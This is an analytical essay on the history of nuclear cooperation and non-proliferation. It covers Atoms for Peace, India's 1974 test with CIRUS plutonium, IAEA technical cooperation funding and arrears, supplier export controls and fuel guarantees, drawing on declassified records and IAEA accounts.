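American officials were frank with each other about their reasons for the programme. The declassified progress report *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* assesses it against a National Security Council policy, NSC 5507/2, under five headings. Only one, atomic progress in friendly countries, is about what recipients would gain. The others are American leadership, "Free World Cohesion", access to foreign uranium and other source materials, and preventing diversion.

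Atoms for Peace was partly propaganda. The historian John Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, describes the benign atom as an instrument of American foreign policy that scientists as well as policymakers promoted to win hearts and minds. The 1960 report praised travelling exhibits, especially those in India and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, both non-aligned countries that Washington and Moscow were courting. The report also mentions rumours that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit with no safeguards. The United States financed Tarapur less than three years later, and the timing suggests, but does not prove, that rivalry helped India's case.

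Export sales were also a motive, though the clearest evidence dates from after the period of the big grants. In 1977 the Department of Energy wanted to add about $162,000 in overheads to the price of a training course for Iranian engineers. The State Department asked for the charge to be waived, partly because American firms hoped to supply Iran with six to eight power reactors, and the Energy Department waived it. When GAO questioned nuclear training two years later, the agencies defended it as a way to win sales and the goodwill of future foreign leaders, as well as to meet American obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

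Hopes for development were also real. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a programme that proposed to lift nations out of poverty and bring advanced science to the developing world. The commission that founded the Argonne school believed that donated fuel would produce no electricity in countries without trained engineers, which suggests that it wanted the programme to work. Development and political motives seldom conflicted while the gifts were cheap. Where they did, as with the bilateral agreements, officials usually put politics first.

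### CIRUS and the explosion of 1974

India was the largest recipient of American nuclear aid, but the reactor that changed supplier policy, CIRUS, came from Canada. It was a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, donated under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. Itty Abraham and M. V. Ramana quote the agreement, in which India promised that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" would serve only peaceful purposes. The United States agreed in 1956 to supply the heavy water, and India gave it a similar assurance. Neither supplier insisted on strong inspections.

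CIRUS produced plutonium in its spent fuel, and India had a reprocessing plant at Trombay to extract it. International inspection would not have closed this gap soon. In 1960 India led the opposition to the IAEA's first safeguards system, and the version the agency's members backed covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat and left out reprocessing plants.

The suppliers foresaw the problem and warned India. The Indian news site Firstpost, reporting on declassified documents, describes an estimate that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year and says Indian officials insisted they were free to use it in a peaceful nuclear explosion. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard any explosive as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. At about that time India stopped releasing plutonium production figures. *The Nixon Administration and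 the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, shows that Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India directly.

The warnings led to little action. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger treated proliferation as a minor matter. In September 1972 an interagency group sent Kissinger a study on how to discourage an Indian nuclear test, but he did not act on it. Analysts put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

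India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. That day, David Schneider cabled the American ambassador from the embassy in New Delhi (*Indian Nuclear Explosion*, 1974). He wrote that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, Washington had a problem with the Indian government, which did not accept the American reading of the heavy-water agreement. He had also checked Indian officials' public statements about their explosives research and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

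Whether India broke its promise depends on the word "peaceful", which the wording quoted from the 1956 agreement did not define. The United States was then about to start Plowshare, its program for peaceful nuclear explosions, and in 1968 Article V of the treaty still offered the potential benefits of such explosions. A supplier cannot add a definition fourteen years later and bind the buyer to it. But Canada and the United States had both told India how they understood the promise before it built the device, and India still used the reactor and heavy water they had supplied. India kept to one possible reading of the promise but knowingly defeated the purpose of the supply. It did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never joined.

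Indian motives are harder to establish, because most of the open files are foreign. The Wilson Center's *Newly Declassified Docs on India's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1973-1976* (2015) introduces a study based on papers from the Nehru Memorial Museum and Library in New Delhi. According to this introduction, some scholars see a strategic plan behind the whole programme and others explain the 1974 test by domestic and foreign politics, but neither group has had archival evidence. The National Security Archive dates the basic decision to produce weapons to the 1980s, which is evidence against the idea that India wanted an arsenal immediately in 1974.

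### Why suppliers tightened the terms

American officials had long reasoned that training and information were a modest risk because nobody could make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they concentrated on guarding those materials. They also believed they could restrain a foreign programme better by taking part in it than by staying away. India's 1974 test undermined both beliefs. India had made the plutonium itself, in a donated reactor, and years of close contact between Canadian and Indian scientists had not prevented the test. The head of Canada's atomic energy board, who knew his Indian counterpart well, had assured American diplomats in 1972 that there was "no chance" of a test under India's current leaders.

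The test also showed how little one supplier could do alone. When Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union supplied them instead. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The IAEA also restricted its training. Between 1958 and 1976, eleven countries had hosted 65 IAEA fellowships in reprocessing. In 1977 the agency limited fellowships in sensitive technologies to people whose governments accepted safeguards on the facilities that would benefit.

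Before then, the United States had not reserved its aid for treaty members, so states that had signed had reason to question what they gained by it. In 1970 it lent India $2.7 million for nuclear material, and in 1973 it lent Pakistan $864,000 for heavy water, although both countries had refused to join.

Most of what is known about the Soviet side comes from Hungarian Foreign Ministry documents. As summarised by the National Security Archive, they show that Moscow tried to dissuade India from testing, kept quiet after the test and put good relations with New Delhi ahead of its worries about proliferation. It did insist on safeguards for what it sold. The evidence for earlier years is mainly American reports. According to Lay's memorandum, Soviet help went mostly to the Soviet bloc, with research reactors for Yugoslavia and Egypt. These reports came from a rival and cannot support a count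 like GAO's for the United States. The IAEA's archives became available only after 2016.

### Did the programme spread the bomb?

Critics argued against Atoms for Peace well before India's test. The political scientist Jacques Hymans traces their case to Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1960s that separating the civilian from the military atom was "a distinction without much difference". Leonard Weiss, in *Atoms for Peace* (2003), concludes that the programme accelerated proliferation. Hymans argues that cooperation may often have slowed weapons work in developing countries, because it gave their scientists more power and made it easier for them to move abroad. A writer in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) concedes that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear knowledge, but argues that secrecy would not have stopped it and that the framework of rules would probably not exist without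 the sharing.

CIRUS shows that civilian help could supply the material for a test, but not that India would have gone without a device if Canada had refused. The files are also inconclusive about the effect of training thousands of engineers in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission followed its former students' careers for a time and reported in 1960 that many held leading posts. But GAO found in 1979 that none of the Energy Department, the State Department or the laboratories routinely tracked what former trainees were doing. Researchers have since turned to statistical comparisons of countries that did and did not receive help.

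## Whether the technical cooperation fund was paid

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, whose origins predate the treaty, is one channel for the aid that Article IV promises. Most of its money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which members contribute voluntarily against a target they agree on beforehand. Because the IAEA publishes the programme's accounts, anyone can compare what governments paid with the target, which is rarely possible for other nuclear aid.

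### How the fund works

The IAEA's General Conference, where every member sits, approves the fund's target for the following year. The agency multiplies the target by a percentage for each member to get that member's indicative share. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the target for 2024 was €96 million. The United States' share was 25 per cent, or €24 million, and China's was 14.7 per cent, or €14.1 million. The smallest share was €960. Payment is voluntary, and governments pledge an amount before paying it. The agency divides total payments by the target to get the rate of attainment.

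A member that wants help proposes projects, usually in line with a medium-term plan drawn up with the agency. IAEA staff screen the proposals under standing rules, and the Board of Governors, the smaller group of members that supervises the agency, approves them in two-year programmes. Recipients also pay a small share of the project costs, which for Argentina came to €96,852 in 2024.

The board can approve a project before there is money for it. The agency marks such projects "footnote-a/", and they wait until somebody offers to pay. The money usually comes as an extrabudgetary contribution, which a government or other donor gives on top of the fund, generally for a purpose it has chosen. Of the programme's €135.4 million in 2024, €34.1 million came from extrabudgetary contributions and €91.2 million from members' payments to the fund. Most of the rest was other income, including the recipients'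 own payments.

The programme is open to states outside the treaty. India and Pakistan, which never joined, both paid their full shares in 2024. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018), a speech by a US assistant secretary of state, lists a food-testing laboratory in Pakistan among the programme's successes. Payments to the fund are good evidence that suppliers kept the Article IV promise of aid, but the aid is a poor reward for restraint because a state can receive it without giving up nuclear weapons.

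### What members paid

| Year | Target (€ million) | Paid (€ million) | Rate of attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 94.1% |
| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 93.5% |
| 2017 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 98.7% |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 92.6% |
| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.4 | 92.4% |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 95.5% |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 97.7% |
| 2023 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 97.5% |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.0% |

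Over these ten years members paid about €828 million towards their targets, which totalled €869 million, a shortfall of less than 5 per cent. The G-77 (2026), the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations, told the IAEA's board that payments for 2025 had reached 99.6 per cent of the target by the end of December.

Of the five nuclear-weapon states, Russia, Britain and France paid their full shares under the scale in 2024, and the United States and China each paid 98.6 per cent of theirs. Together the five supplied just over half of the fund's receipts.

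Most of the members that paid nothing were poor or very small. Of the 177 members on the scale, 111 paid their share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, but 34 of those 50 had shares below €10,000. Spain left the largest gap, about two fifths of the shortfall. Its share was nearly €2 million, but it pledged €470,000 and paid none of it that year. Chile, Iran and New Zealand also paid nothing. Nigeria pledged its full share of €168,000 but paid €383. Cameroon paid more than five times its share.

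Raising money was harder when the agency was young. American officials expected voluntary contributions for 1960 to fall at least a third short of the goal, and at least half of the money to come from the United States. In 2024 the United States supplied about a quarter of the fund.

### A target that donors help to set

A high rate of attainment means governments paid what they had agreed to pay. But donors help set the target, so a donor that wants to give less can argue for a lower target and then meet it in full.

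The fund's target rose by about 14 per cent between 2016 and 2024, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a quarter, so the fund's planned purchasing power fell. Measured from 2015, however, the target outpaced prices, because it had jumped by 21 per cent between 2015 and 2016. Meanwhile, the number of states asking for help grew. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), the director general, Rafael Grossi, writes that 20 countries had joined in ten years.

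The rate of attainment rose to 99.6 per cent in 2025, but the programme's total new resources fell, as did its new extrabudgetary contributions. The G-77 welcomed the rate but noted the declines "with concern". For 2026 the IAEA expected €129.1 million, made up of €92.1 million from the fund for core projects, €2 million from recipients and €35 million in extrabudgetary money. That would be about €6 million less than the programme had in 2024.

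The sums are small for the number of countries that share them. Grossi said in his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of June 2025 that the programme had supported 151 countries and territories in 2024. Divided equally, its income of €135.4 million that year would have given each about €900,000. A large power reactor costing €5 billion, a low price for recent reactors in Western Europe, would take 37 years of income at that level. Even a fully paid fund could never have supplied the electricity that Eisenhower's speech led poor countries to hope for.

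Developing countries also compare the fund with the agency's spending on inspections. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) puts regular-budget spending on nuclear verification at €164.4 million, against the €91.2 million that members paid into the fund. That comparison leaves out much of the help. With extrabudgetary and other income, the programme had €135.4 million, and another €28.9 million from the regular budget went on managing it, for a total of €164.3 million, almost the same as the spending on inspections. A further €46.2 million of the regular budget went on nuclear techniques for development and the environment, though inspections also receive some voluntary money on top of their regular budget.

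The two activities differ more in how the agency can raise the money. Members must pay dues to the regular budget, which pays for inspections, but they can choose whether to contribute to the fund. Donors have a legal reason for this difference. In May 2026, during talks on the 2027 budget, the EU (2026) argued that the agency must have the resources to meet its legal obligations under its safeguards agreements. No agreement obliges the agency to supply a given number of cancer machines. The budget thus has the same imbalance as the treaty, which sets a definite duty to admit inspectors but an open-ended duty to help.

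### What the money bought

Health and nutrition made up the largest part of the programme in 2024, followed by food and agriculture and then by nuclear training. Grossi reported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits that year, and 180 regional and interregional training courses. More than 3,700 people attended training.

Much of the recent equipment is for cancer care. Under the Rays of Hope initiative, the agency has provided linear accelerators for radiotherapy to Kenya, Malawi and Niger. Benin and Senegal received scanners that trace a radioactive substance through the body, and countries in Latin America received mammography units. A food initiative run with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization equipped laboratories in 16 Asian and Pacific countries. The agency is also helping to build a national water-quality laboratory in Niger with World Bank money.

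Help with nuclear power is mainly advice. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and four other African countries have hosted IAEA teams that assess whether a country is ready for a power programme. The country must then find a supplier and a lender.

The technical cooperation programme gives the most help with the uses of nuclear technology that worry suppliers least, and a government that wanted a domestic fuel industry would not get help with it there.

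It is harder to establish how well the projects worked. Ford gave the 2018 conference a long country-by-country list of achievements, drawn from the agency's own records. The most convincing used the sterile insect technique, in which workers breed a pest in large numbers, sterilise the males with radiation and release them, so that wild females mate without producing young. Ford credited the programme with helping to eradicate the tsetse fly from Unguja, an island in Tanzania, and so ending livestock losses of about $2 million a year. This example is convincing because eradication can be checked and the technique depends on radiation.

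Claims about harvests are weaker. Ford said that new rice varieties had tripled production in Bangladesh over several decades, and that Tanzania had learned how to quadruple its tea yields. But farmers also adopted more fertiliser and irrigation in those decades, and Ford did not compare these results with those of farms that went without the agency's help. He also had an interest in the programme looking successful, since he was defending the record of its largest donor.

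The agency's own measure, the implementation rate, was 86 per cent in 2024. It compares the work carried out with the budget, so a project can score well even if nobody maintains the machine it leaves behind. In 1979, American auditors criticised the lack of follow-up on foreign trainees. In 2025, after more than sixty years of courses, the IAEA reported that it had developed pilot knowledge tests and follow-up surveys to see what participants in its training had learned.

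### The complaint and the donors' reply

The IAEA's General Conference has repeatedly called for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". The G-77 told the board in June 2026 that the programme still lacked such resources. It objected in particular to a growing dependence on extrabudgetary contributions, which it said could not be relied on and should not replace the fund.

The accounts support the complaint about extrabudgetary money. These contributions rose from €12.3 million in 2019 to €44.1 million in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and fell to €23.5 million in 2021. Donors also move between causes. In 2024 the agency received €10.6 million less for Rays of Hope than the year before, and €6.9 million more for its food initiative. A hospital planning a radiotherapy department over ten years cannot count on donors' interests staying the same.

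The fund has been much steadier. Members approve the target before the year begins, and payments have come within 8 per cent of it every year since 2015, which is predictable enough to plan around. The main dispute is whether the fund is large enough, and that depends on how much need the programme is supposed to meet. The G-77 has asked the agency to publish more about the growth in participants and demand, which would give both sides better evidence.

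Developing countries also do not want the agency to make projects conditional on nuclear security measures or alignment with the UN's development goals. They complain, too, about governments that delay or refuse equipment and deny visas to their experts. The accounts would not show any of this, because a donor can pay its full share and still block a shipment or turn away a trainee.

Ford's 2018 speech gives the fullest version of the donors' reply. He applied the suppliers' familiar argument, that inspections and export rules create the trust that makes sharing possible, to medical and farm projects. He also stressed American generosity, saying that the United States gave nearly a third of the programme's extrabudgetary income between 2011 and 2017, more than the next eleven donors combined.

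He put American extrabudgetary contributions since 2010 at more than $374 million, a figure that covers peaceful nuclear activities across the IAEA, not just technical cooperation. All donors together gave the technical cooperation programme only about €70 million in extrabudgetary money between 2015 and 2018, so most of the American sum must have gone elsewhere in the agency.

Ford's argument about trust is strongest for sensitive technology. It is a much weaker explanation for the size of a fund that supports hospitals and crops, though statistical studies have examined whether some of the agency's projects helped weapons programmes.

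The EU, whose members include several large donors, said in May 2026 that it supported "needs-based" technical cooperation. It accepted a budget for 2027 with no increase for inflation, but warned that a series of such budgets would eventually harm the agency's work. It also complained that the agency's work on nuclear security, which means protecting material from theft and sabotage, depended too heavily on extrabudgetary funding. Nuclear security is a priority for many donors, and they object when it depends on voluntary contributions, much as the G-77 does with technical cooperation.

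### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

While members were paying the voluntary fund almost in full, they fell badly behind on their compulsory dues. At the end of 2024 they owed the regular budget €48.8 million, including arrears from earlier years. The EU (2026) reported in May that €124.2 million was outstanding in the 2025 accounts, nearly a third of that year's dues, and called the increase unprecedented.

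In June Grossi told the board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The EU (2026) said that more than half of the members, including the largest contributors, had not yet paid their 2026 dues. The agency had faced a similar shortage in September 2023, when Grossi said he did not know whether he could pay salaries a month later (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). Its finances recovered temporarily in 2024 after members responded.

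The EU did not name the late payers, but John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, did so in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published in The Korea Times in September 2026. They wrote that the United States and China, which together account for 45 per cent of the budget, had increasingly failed to pay on time, and they called the delays bullying. They also blamed the Geneva Group, an informal group of major, mostly Western contributors that has pressed UN bodies since the 1980s to hold their budgets down. They argued that this policy made the agency rely more on voluntary payments, which can give donors too much influence over its work.

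Unless their shares changed greatly, payments to the fund could not have reached 99.6 per cent in 2025 without both countries, whose combined share of its target was nearly 40 per cent in 2024. Their late dues therefore do not look like a withdrawal from technical cooperation in particular. In August 2026, while running for UN secretary-general, Grossi offered one explanation for American conduct. TASS, in *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, quoted him on the money Washington was withholding from the United Nations as a whole. He said he did not find it "illogical" for a country that pays so much and dislikes the institution's direction to hold back, but that the dues were an obligation.

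A government that pays its IAEA dues late breaks a definite promise, and the evidence for this is much clearer than any in the argument over Article IV. Late payment harms recipients of technical cooperation as well as inspectors. The regular budget pays for managing the technical cooperation programme, at a planned €31.1 million in 2026, so the agency could have money in the fund for a project but be unable to pay the staff who run it. Members lose their votes in the agency's governing bodies only when they are more than two years behind, so a large contributor can pay many months late every year without a formal penalty.

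## Export controls, fuel guarantees and the complaints they drew

Exporting states that refuse to sell nuclear equipment often rely on rules they wrote after the treaty came into force, usually without giving the buyers a vote.

| Rule | Who decided | Recipients' part | What suppliers withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger list, 1974 | Exporting parties to the treaty | None at first; Review Conferences later approved | Listed goods, unless inspectors can follow them |
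| IAEA limit on sensitive training, 1977 | The IAEA | Developing countries hold seats on its board | Fellowships, unless the government accepts safeguards on the facilities that benefit |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, 1978 | Fifteen industrial states | None | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, at each seller's discretion |
| US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | Congress and the president | None | Fuel and reactors, unless all the buyer's nuclear activities are under safeguards |
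| Suppliers' group rule on full safeguards, 1992 | Members of the group | None at first; all treaty parties endorsed it in 1995 | Listed goods, on the same condition as the US law |
| Suppliers' group rules on enrichment and reprocessing, 2011 | 46 members | Only for recipients that were members | Those two technologies, unless the buyer meets a list of criteria |

### From a list of goods to a policy of restraint

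Article III, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, does not list the equipment it covers, so an exporter that read it loosely could undercut one that read it strictly. In 1971 a group of exporting governments began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to agree on a list, which they published in 1974. The sale of a listed item, such as a reactor vessel, "triggers" IAEA inspection. The buyer must also promise not to use the item for nuclear explosives, and must attach the same conditions if it resells the item.

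The Zangger Committee based its work on Article III, as its members explained in a working paper for the United Nations (2005). It could ensure that a buyer's enrichment plant was inspected, but it had no grounds for stopping the sale. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and stayed outside the committee. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. Brazil and Pakistan were not parties to the treaty, and South Korea had just ratified it.

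A year after India's nuclear explosion, the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to London. These seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By the time the IAEA published the group's guidelines in 1978, it had fifteen members, none of them a developing country. Members promised "restraint" in selling plants that could make weapons material. If a buyer copied a plant it had bought, the copy also had to be open to inspection. A buyer of enrichment technology needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

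The guidelines have no legal force, and each government still issues its own licences. South Korea gave up its purchase in 1976 under American pressure, and France stopped work on the Pakistani plant in 1978, but West Germany went ahead with its sale to Brazil.

In 1977 the IAEA made its help with sensitive technology conditional, a change sometimes described as an end to that help. Its board later extended the approach to technical assistance in enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and plutonium handling. Developing countries sat on the board, so recipients could vote on this policy, as they could not in the London suppliers' group.

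### The American law of 1978

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act went further than the London guidelines. From 1980, non-nuclear-weapon states could import American reactors and fuel only if they had put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that partners would need American consent before reprocessing US-supplied fuel.

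India lost the most. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to fuel the Tarapur power station for thirty years, and India promised to use no other fuel there. Tarapur was under inspection, but other Indian plants were not, and a new American law made inspection of all of them a condition of supply. American deliveries stopped after a last disputed shipment in 1980, and France took over the supply in 1982. India's nuclear test gave Congress a strong reason for the law, but the 1963 agreement had not made fuel for Tarapur depend on inspections elsewhere. The United States therefore broke a definite promise to India, though not one made under Article IV, because India had never joined the treaty.

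The consent rule also affected states that had joined the treaty. Japan ratified it in 1976 and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. A year later, it still had to negotiate with the Carter administration before starting its reprocessing plant at Tokai, because the spent fuel had come from the United States under an older agreement that required consent. It received permission for limited operation. The European Community refused for years to renegotiate its agreement, and successive presidents waived the requirement annually. Washington thus made exceptions for the partners it most needed to keep, and less influential recipients had reason to doubt that compliance would earn them the same treatment.

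### Full safeguards in 1992 and enrichment rules in 2011

The suppliers' group did not adopt the American condition of full safeguards until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's hidden enrichment programme. The rule added almost no burden for treaty members, since they had already agreed to inspection of all their nuclear material. It hurt states outside the treaty, and so gave membership a material advantage it had largely lacked in 1970. The group weakened that advantage in 2008 by exempting India.

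Suppliers argued longer over enrichment and reprocessing. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that they refuse both technologies to any state that did not already have a working full-scale plant. Several members of the group hoped to have plants of their own and resisted a permanent division between states with plants and states without them. At a meeting in the Netherlands in 2011, the group agreed on criteria for sales instead. The buyer must be a treaty party in good standing with the inspectors and must apply export controls itself. It must also have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, or belong to a regional inspection system such as the one Argentina and Brazil run. A seller of an enrichment plant should also avoid handing over the knowledge needed to design and build another.

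Argentina and Brazil were members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its 2011 rules accommodated them. Countries outside the group had no such influence. In 2010 the president of the treaty's Review Conference had written in his summary that every state was free to decide whether to conclude an additional protocol. That remained legally true after 2011, but a state with neither an additional protocol nor a regional safeguards system could no longer expect any member of the group to sell it enrichment technology.

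### Breach of the exchange, or enforcement of the ban

Governments argued most openly over these rules at the 1995 Review and Extension Conference. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation that followed the debate, sets out both positions in *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Iran's delegates said that states had understood Article IV to mean unrestricted and even preferential access. They described the suppliers' groups as closed and secretive, and wanted all treaty parties to decide together on any export rules that proved necessary. Indonesia also wanted to replace the existing rules with universal and legally binding ones.

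The suppliers replied that the rules made trade possible. Canada called them "not roadblocks but confidence building measures". Germany said that as a major exporter it was obliged to prevent the misuse of what it sold. France, speaking for the European Union, said that exchange was normal and that the controls obstructed only countries that had put themselves "beyond the pale", naming Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

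The Zangger Committee, which then had 29 members, answered the charge of secrecy by saying that any actual or potential supplier willing to apply its rules could join. Countries that only bought nuclear goods were still excluded. By 2000 the committee had 35 members, according to a United Nations document list (2000). They included China, but South Africa was the only African member and Argentina the only Latin American one.

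Suppliers also say that they are carrying out the treaty's own ban on aiding weapons. This argument is weaker for some sellers than for others, because Article I, which forbids assistance to a weapons programme, binds only the nuclear-weapon states. Article III binds every exporter but requires only that safeguards cover the goods. When the suppliers met in London in 1975, West Germany, Canada and Japan therefore had no express treaty duty to withhold an inspected enrichment plant from a member in good standing. The parties narrowed this gap only in 2010, with a political commitment that urged every exporter to ensure that its nuclear sales did not directly or indirectly assist weapons development.

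The Zangger list carries out Article III and breaks no promise. The demand for full safeguards goes beyond the treaty's wording, but it serves the treaty's purpose and the recipients approved it. The complaint is strongest against the rules on enrichment and reprocessing, which also apply to members that have kept all their commitments. Even there, I think the suppliers narrowed the promise of exchange rather than broke it, since they were openly keeping this technology to themselves when states were deciding whether to sign. But after 1975 the suppliers also stopped competing. A buyer that one government had refused could no longer count on another to sell, and nobody had warned the signatories of 1968 that the sellers would act together.

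It is harder to say how much civilian development the rules prevented. In 1995 Indonesia said it was satisfied with nuclear co-operation so far, and Malaysia said it had not experienced discrimination, though it wanted a forum where others could complain. Australia attributed the slow spread of nuclear technology to its cost, the shortage of finance and trained people, cheaper energy and public opinion. Britain also considered these greater obstacles than export controls. Both countries are suppliers and so had reason to play down the effect of the controls, but the failure of forecasts that nuclear power would be cheap supports their view. Iran complained most insistently, but it was secretly buying centrifuge technology at the time, which makes its claims about peaceful trade less credible.

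Members of the suppliers' group tell one another in confidence when they refuse to sell dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses. Recipients and outside researchers cannot count those refusals or check the reasons for them. Suppliers who cite the lack of documented harm are relying partly on records they keep confidential.

### Fuel guarantees

A country that runs power reactors has a legitimate reason to want its own enrichment plant. It must refuel each reactor every year or two, and only a few companies and governments sell enriched uranium. Supply proved uncertain in the 1970s. The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, and in 1977 Canada halted uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan until they accepted stricter conditions, even though Japan and West Germany had already joined the treaty.

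A fuel guarantee is meant to remove this reason for building a plant. If a supplier cuts off a customer for political reasons, another supplier or a reserve provides the fuel. President Carter's administration started the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation in 1977 to study the question. The study, which ended in 1980, found that no technical arrangement could by itself keep civilian fuel-making safe from military use.

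The IAEA's board then set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all the agency's members. Recipients wanted contracts that sellers could not reopen, while suppliers wanted to be able to change their non-proliferation conditions when circumstances changed, as the United States and Canada had just done. The committee stopped meeting in 1987 without agreement, and a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear co-operation also failed that year.

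The American law of 1978 also directed the president to negotiate an international fuel authority that would guarantee supply. Congress wanted the guarantee to cover only countries that set up no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own. The authority was never created. Governments made similar offers after 2004. In 2006, six countries that sold enriched uranium proposed a back-up supply system for customers that did not pursue sensitive fuel-making.

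Recipients distrusted these offers largely because their own commitment would be harder to reverse than the supplier's. A country that closes an enrichment programme loses its engineers and would need years to rebuild it, whereas a supplier can reconsider its guarantee after an election. The United States and Canada had both changed the terms of existing supply in the late 1970s. Suppliers would also help to judge whether a customer still qualified, so a customer might lose the guarantee in the kind of political dispute it was meant to protect against.

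The offers would also have created another permanent division, between states that already had enrichment plants and would keep them and states that had renounced the bomb and would now be renouncing a civilian industry as well. Some of the states that objected most, such as Brazil and South Africa, had uranium of their own and hoped to sell it enriched, which a fuel guarantee would not help them do.

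Suppliers had a reasonable answer on cost. The commercial market has been dependable for most customers, and a plant that serves only a few reactors makes fuel for more than the market price. A government that insists on one anyway will attract suspicion. But a dependable market also makes a fuel guarantee less valuable, so the guarantee is a poor return for a permanent concession.

Countries do not have to make that concession to use the fuel reserves that governments eventually created. The IAEA's board approved a Russian reserve of low-enriched uranium in November 2009, although several developing countries voted against it. In 2006 NTI, an American foundation, had offered $50 million towards a fuel bank owned by the IAEA, on condition that governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates contributed the money. The board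 approved the bank in December 2010 with no votes against, although Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained.

Kazakhstan agreed to host the IAEA's fuel bank at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. A state may buy from the bank if its fuel supply has failed and it cannot restore that supply commercially or through another government. The state must have full safeguards in force and no unresolved safeguards question before the IAEA's board. It must pay the market price in advance, but it does not have to give up enrichment.

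Recipients could accept the bank because it left their rights intact, but for the same reason it does little to restrain them. A state can qualify for the bank and still build its own enrichment plant. The reserve would carry a country with one or two reactors through a cut-off of a few years, but a country with a large fleet would soon use it up, and such countries have the best economic case for enriching their own uranium. No state drew on the bank in its first five years. That may count as success for an insurance fund, but it leaves untested whether the bank would release fuel in a crisis.

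### What the parties agreed at Review Conferences

Review Conferences are the only meetings where recipients can judge the supplier rules with the same formal standing as the suppliers. They work by consensus, so an agreed text shows what both sides could tolerate. The 1975 and 1985 conferences endorsed the Zangger Committee's work. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote the history of the treaty's negotiation, presided in 1985. He obtained a declaration partly by letting delegations agree to disagree, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

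In 1995 the committee on peaceful uses had almost finished its report when Iran's delegate, citing explicit instructions from his government, insisted on adding a paragraph against "unilaterally enforced restrictive measures". President Clinton had just attacked Iran's purchase of a Russian reactor and called for a trade embargo. The other non-aligned states did not support the paragraph, and Iran dropped it on the last day. ACRONYM reports that the conference had agreed on three quarters of the final declaration when it gave up on it, mainly because of disputes over nuclear disarmament.

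The conference adopted a set of principles alongside the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book* (2026). The parties agreed that the undertakings on the fullest possible exchange "should be fully implemented" and that non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty should have preferential treatment. They also asked for transparency in export controls, through dialogue among all interested parties. The suppliers obtained endorsement of full safeguards as a condition for new sales. Iran had tried to have the IAEA named the "sole body" for verifying compliance, which would have helped Iran challenge the suppliers' groups, but the parties named the agency only the competent authority.

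Suppliers did some of what they had promised on transparency. ACRONYM's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a later account, records that Italy listed the steps taken by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it then chaired, and that the United States called export controls "more transparent than ever". Egypt disagreed, and several non-aligned states complained that the controls still hindered the exchange. Explaining the rules to outsiders satisfied the 1995 wording but did not give them the vote that Iran and Indonesia had asked for.

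The promise of preferential treatment for treaty members has been kept less well. The IAEA told the 1995 conference that it gave technical assistance without regard to treaty membership, and it still does. The agency has its own statute and some members outside the treaty, so it may have had little choice, but the governments that made the promise are also its largest donors.

*The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (Johnson, 2000) reports that the conference's president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, called the agreed document a "delicate, hard-won compromise". On export controls, the parties asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and that their guidelines not hamper peaceful nuclear development. They also expected wider use of additional protocols to make nuclear trade easier. Recipients could read the export-control wording as limiting the suppliers' groups, while suppliers could read it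 as accepting that the groups would continue.

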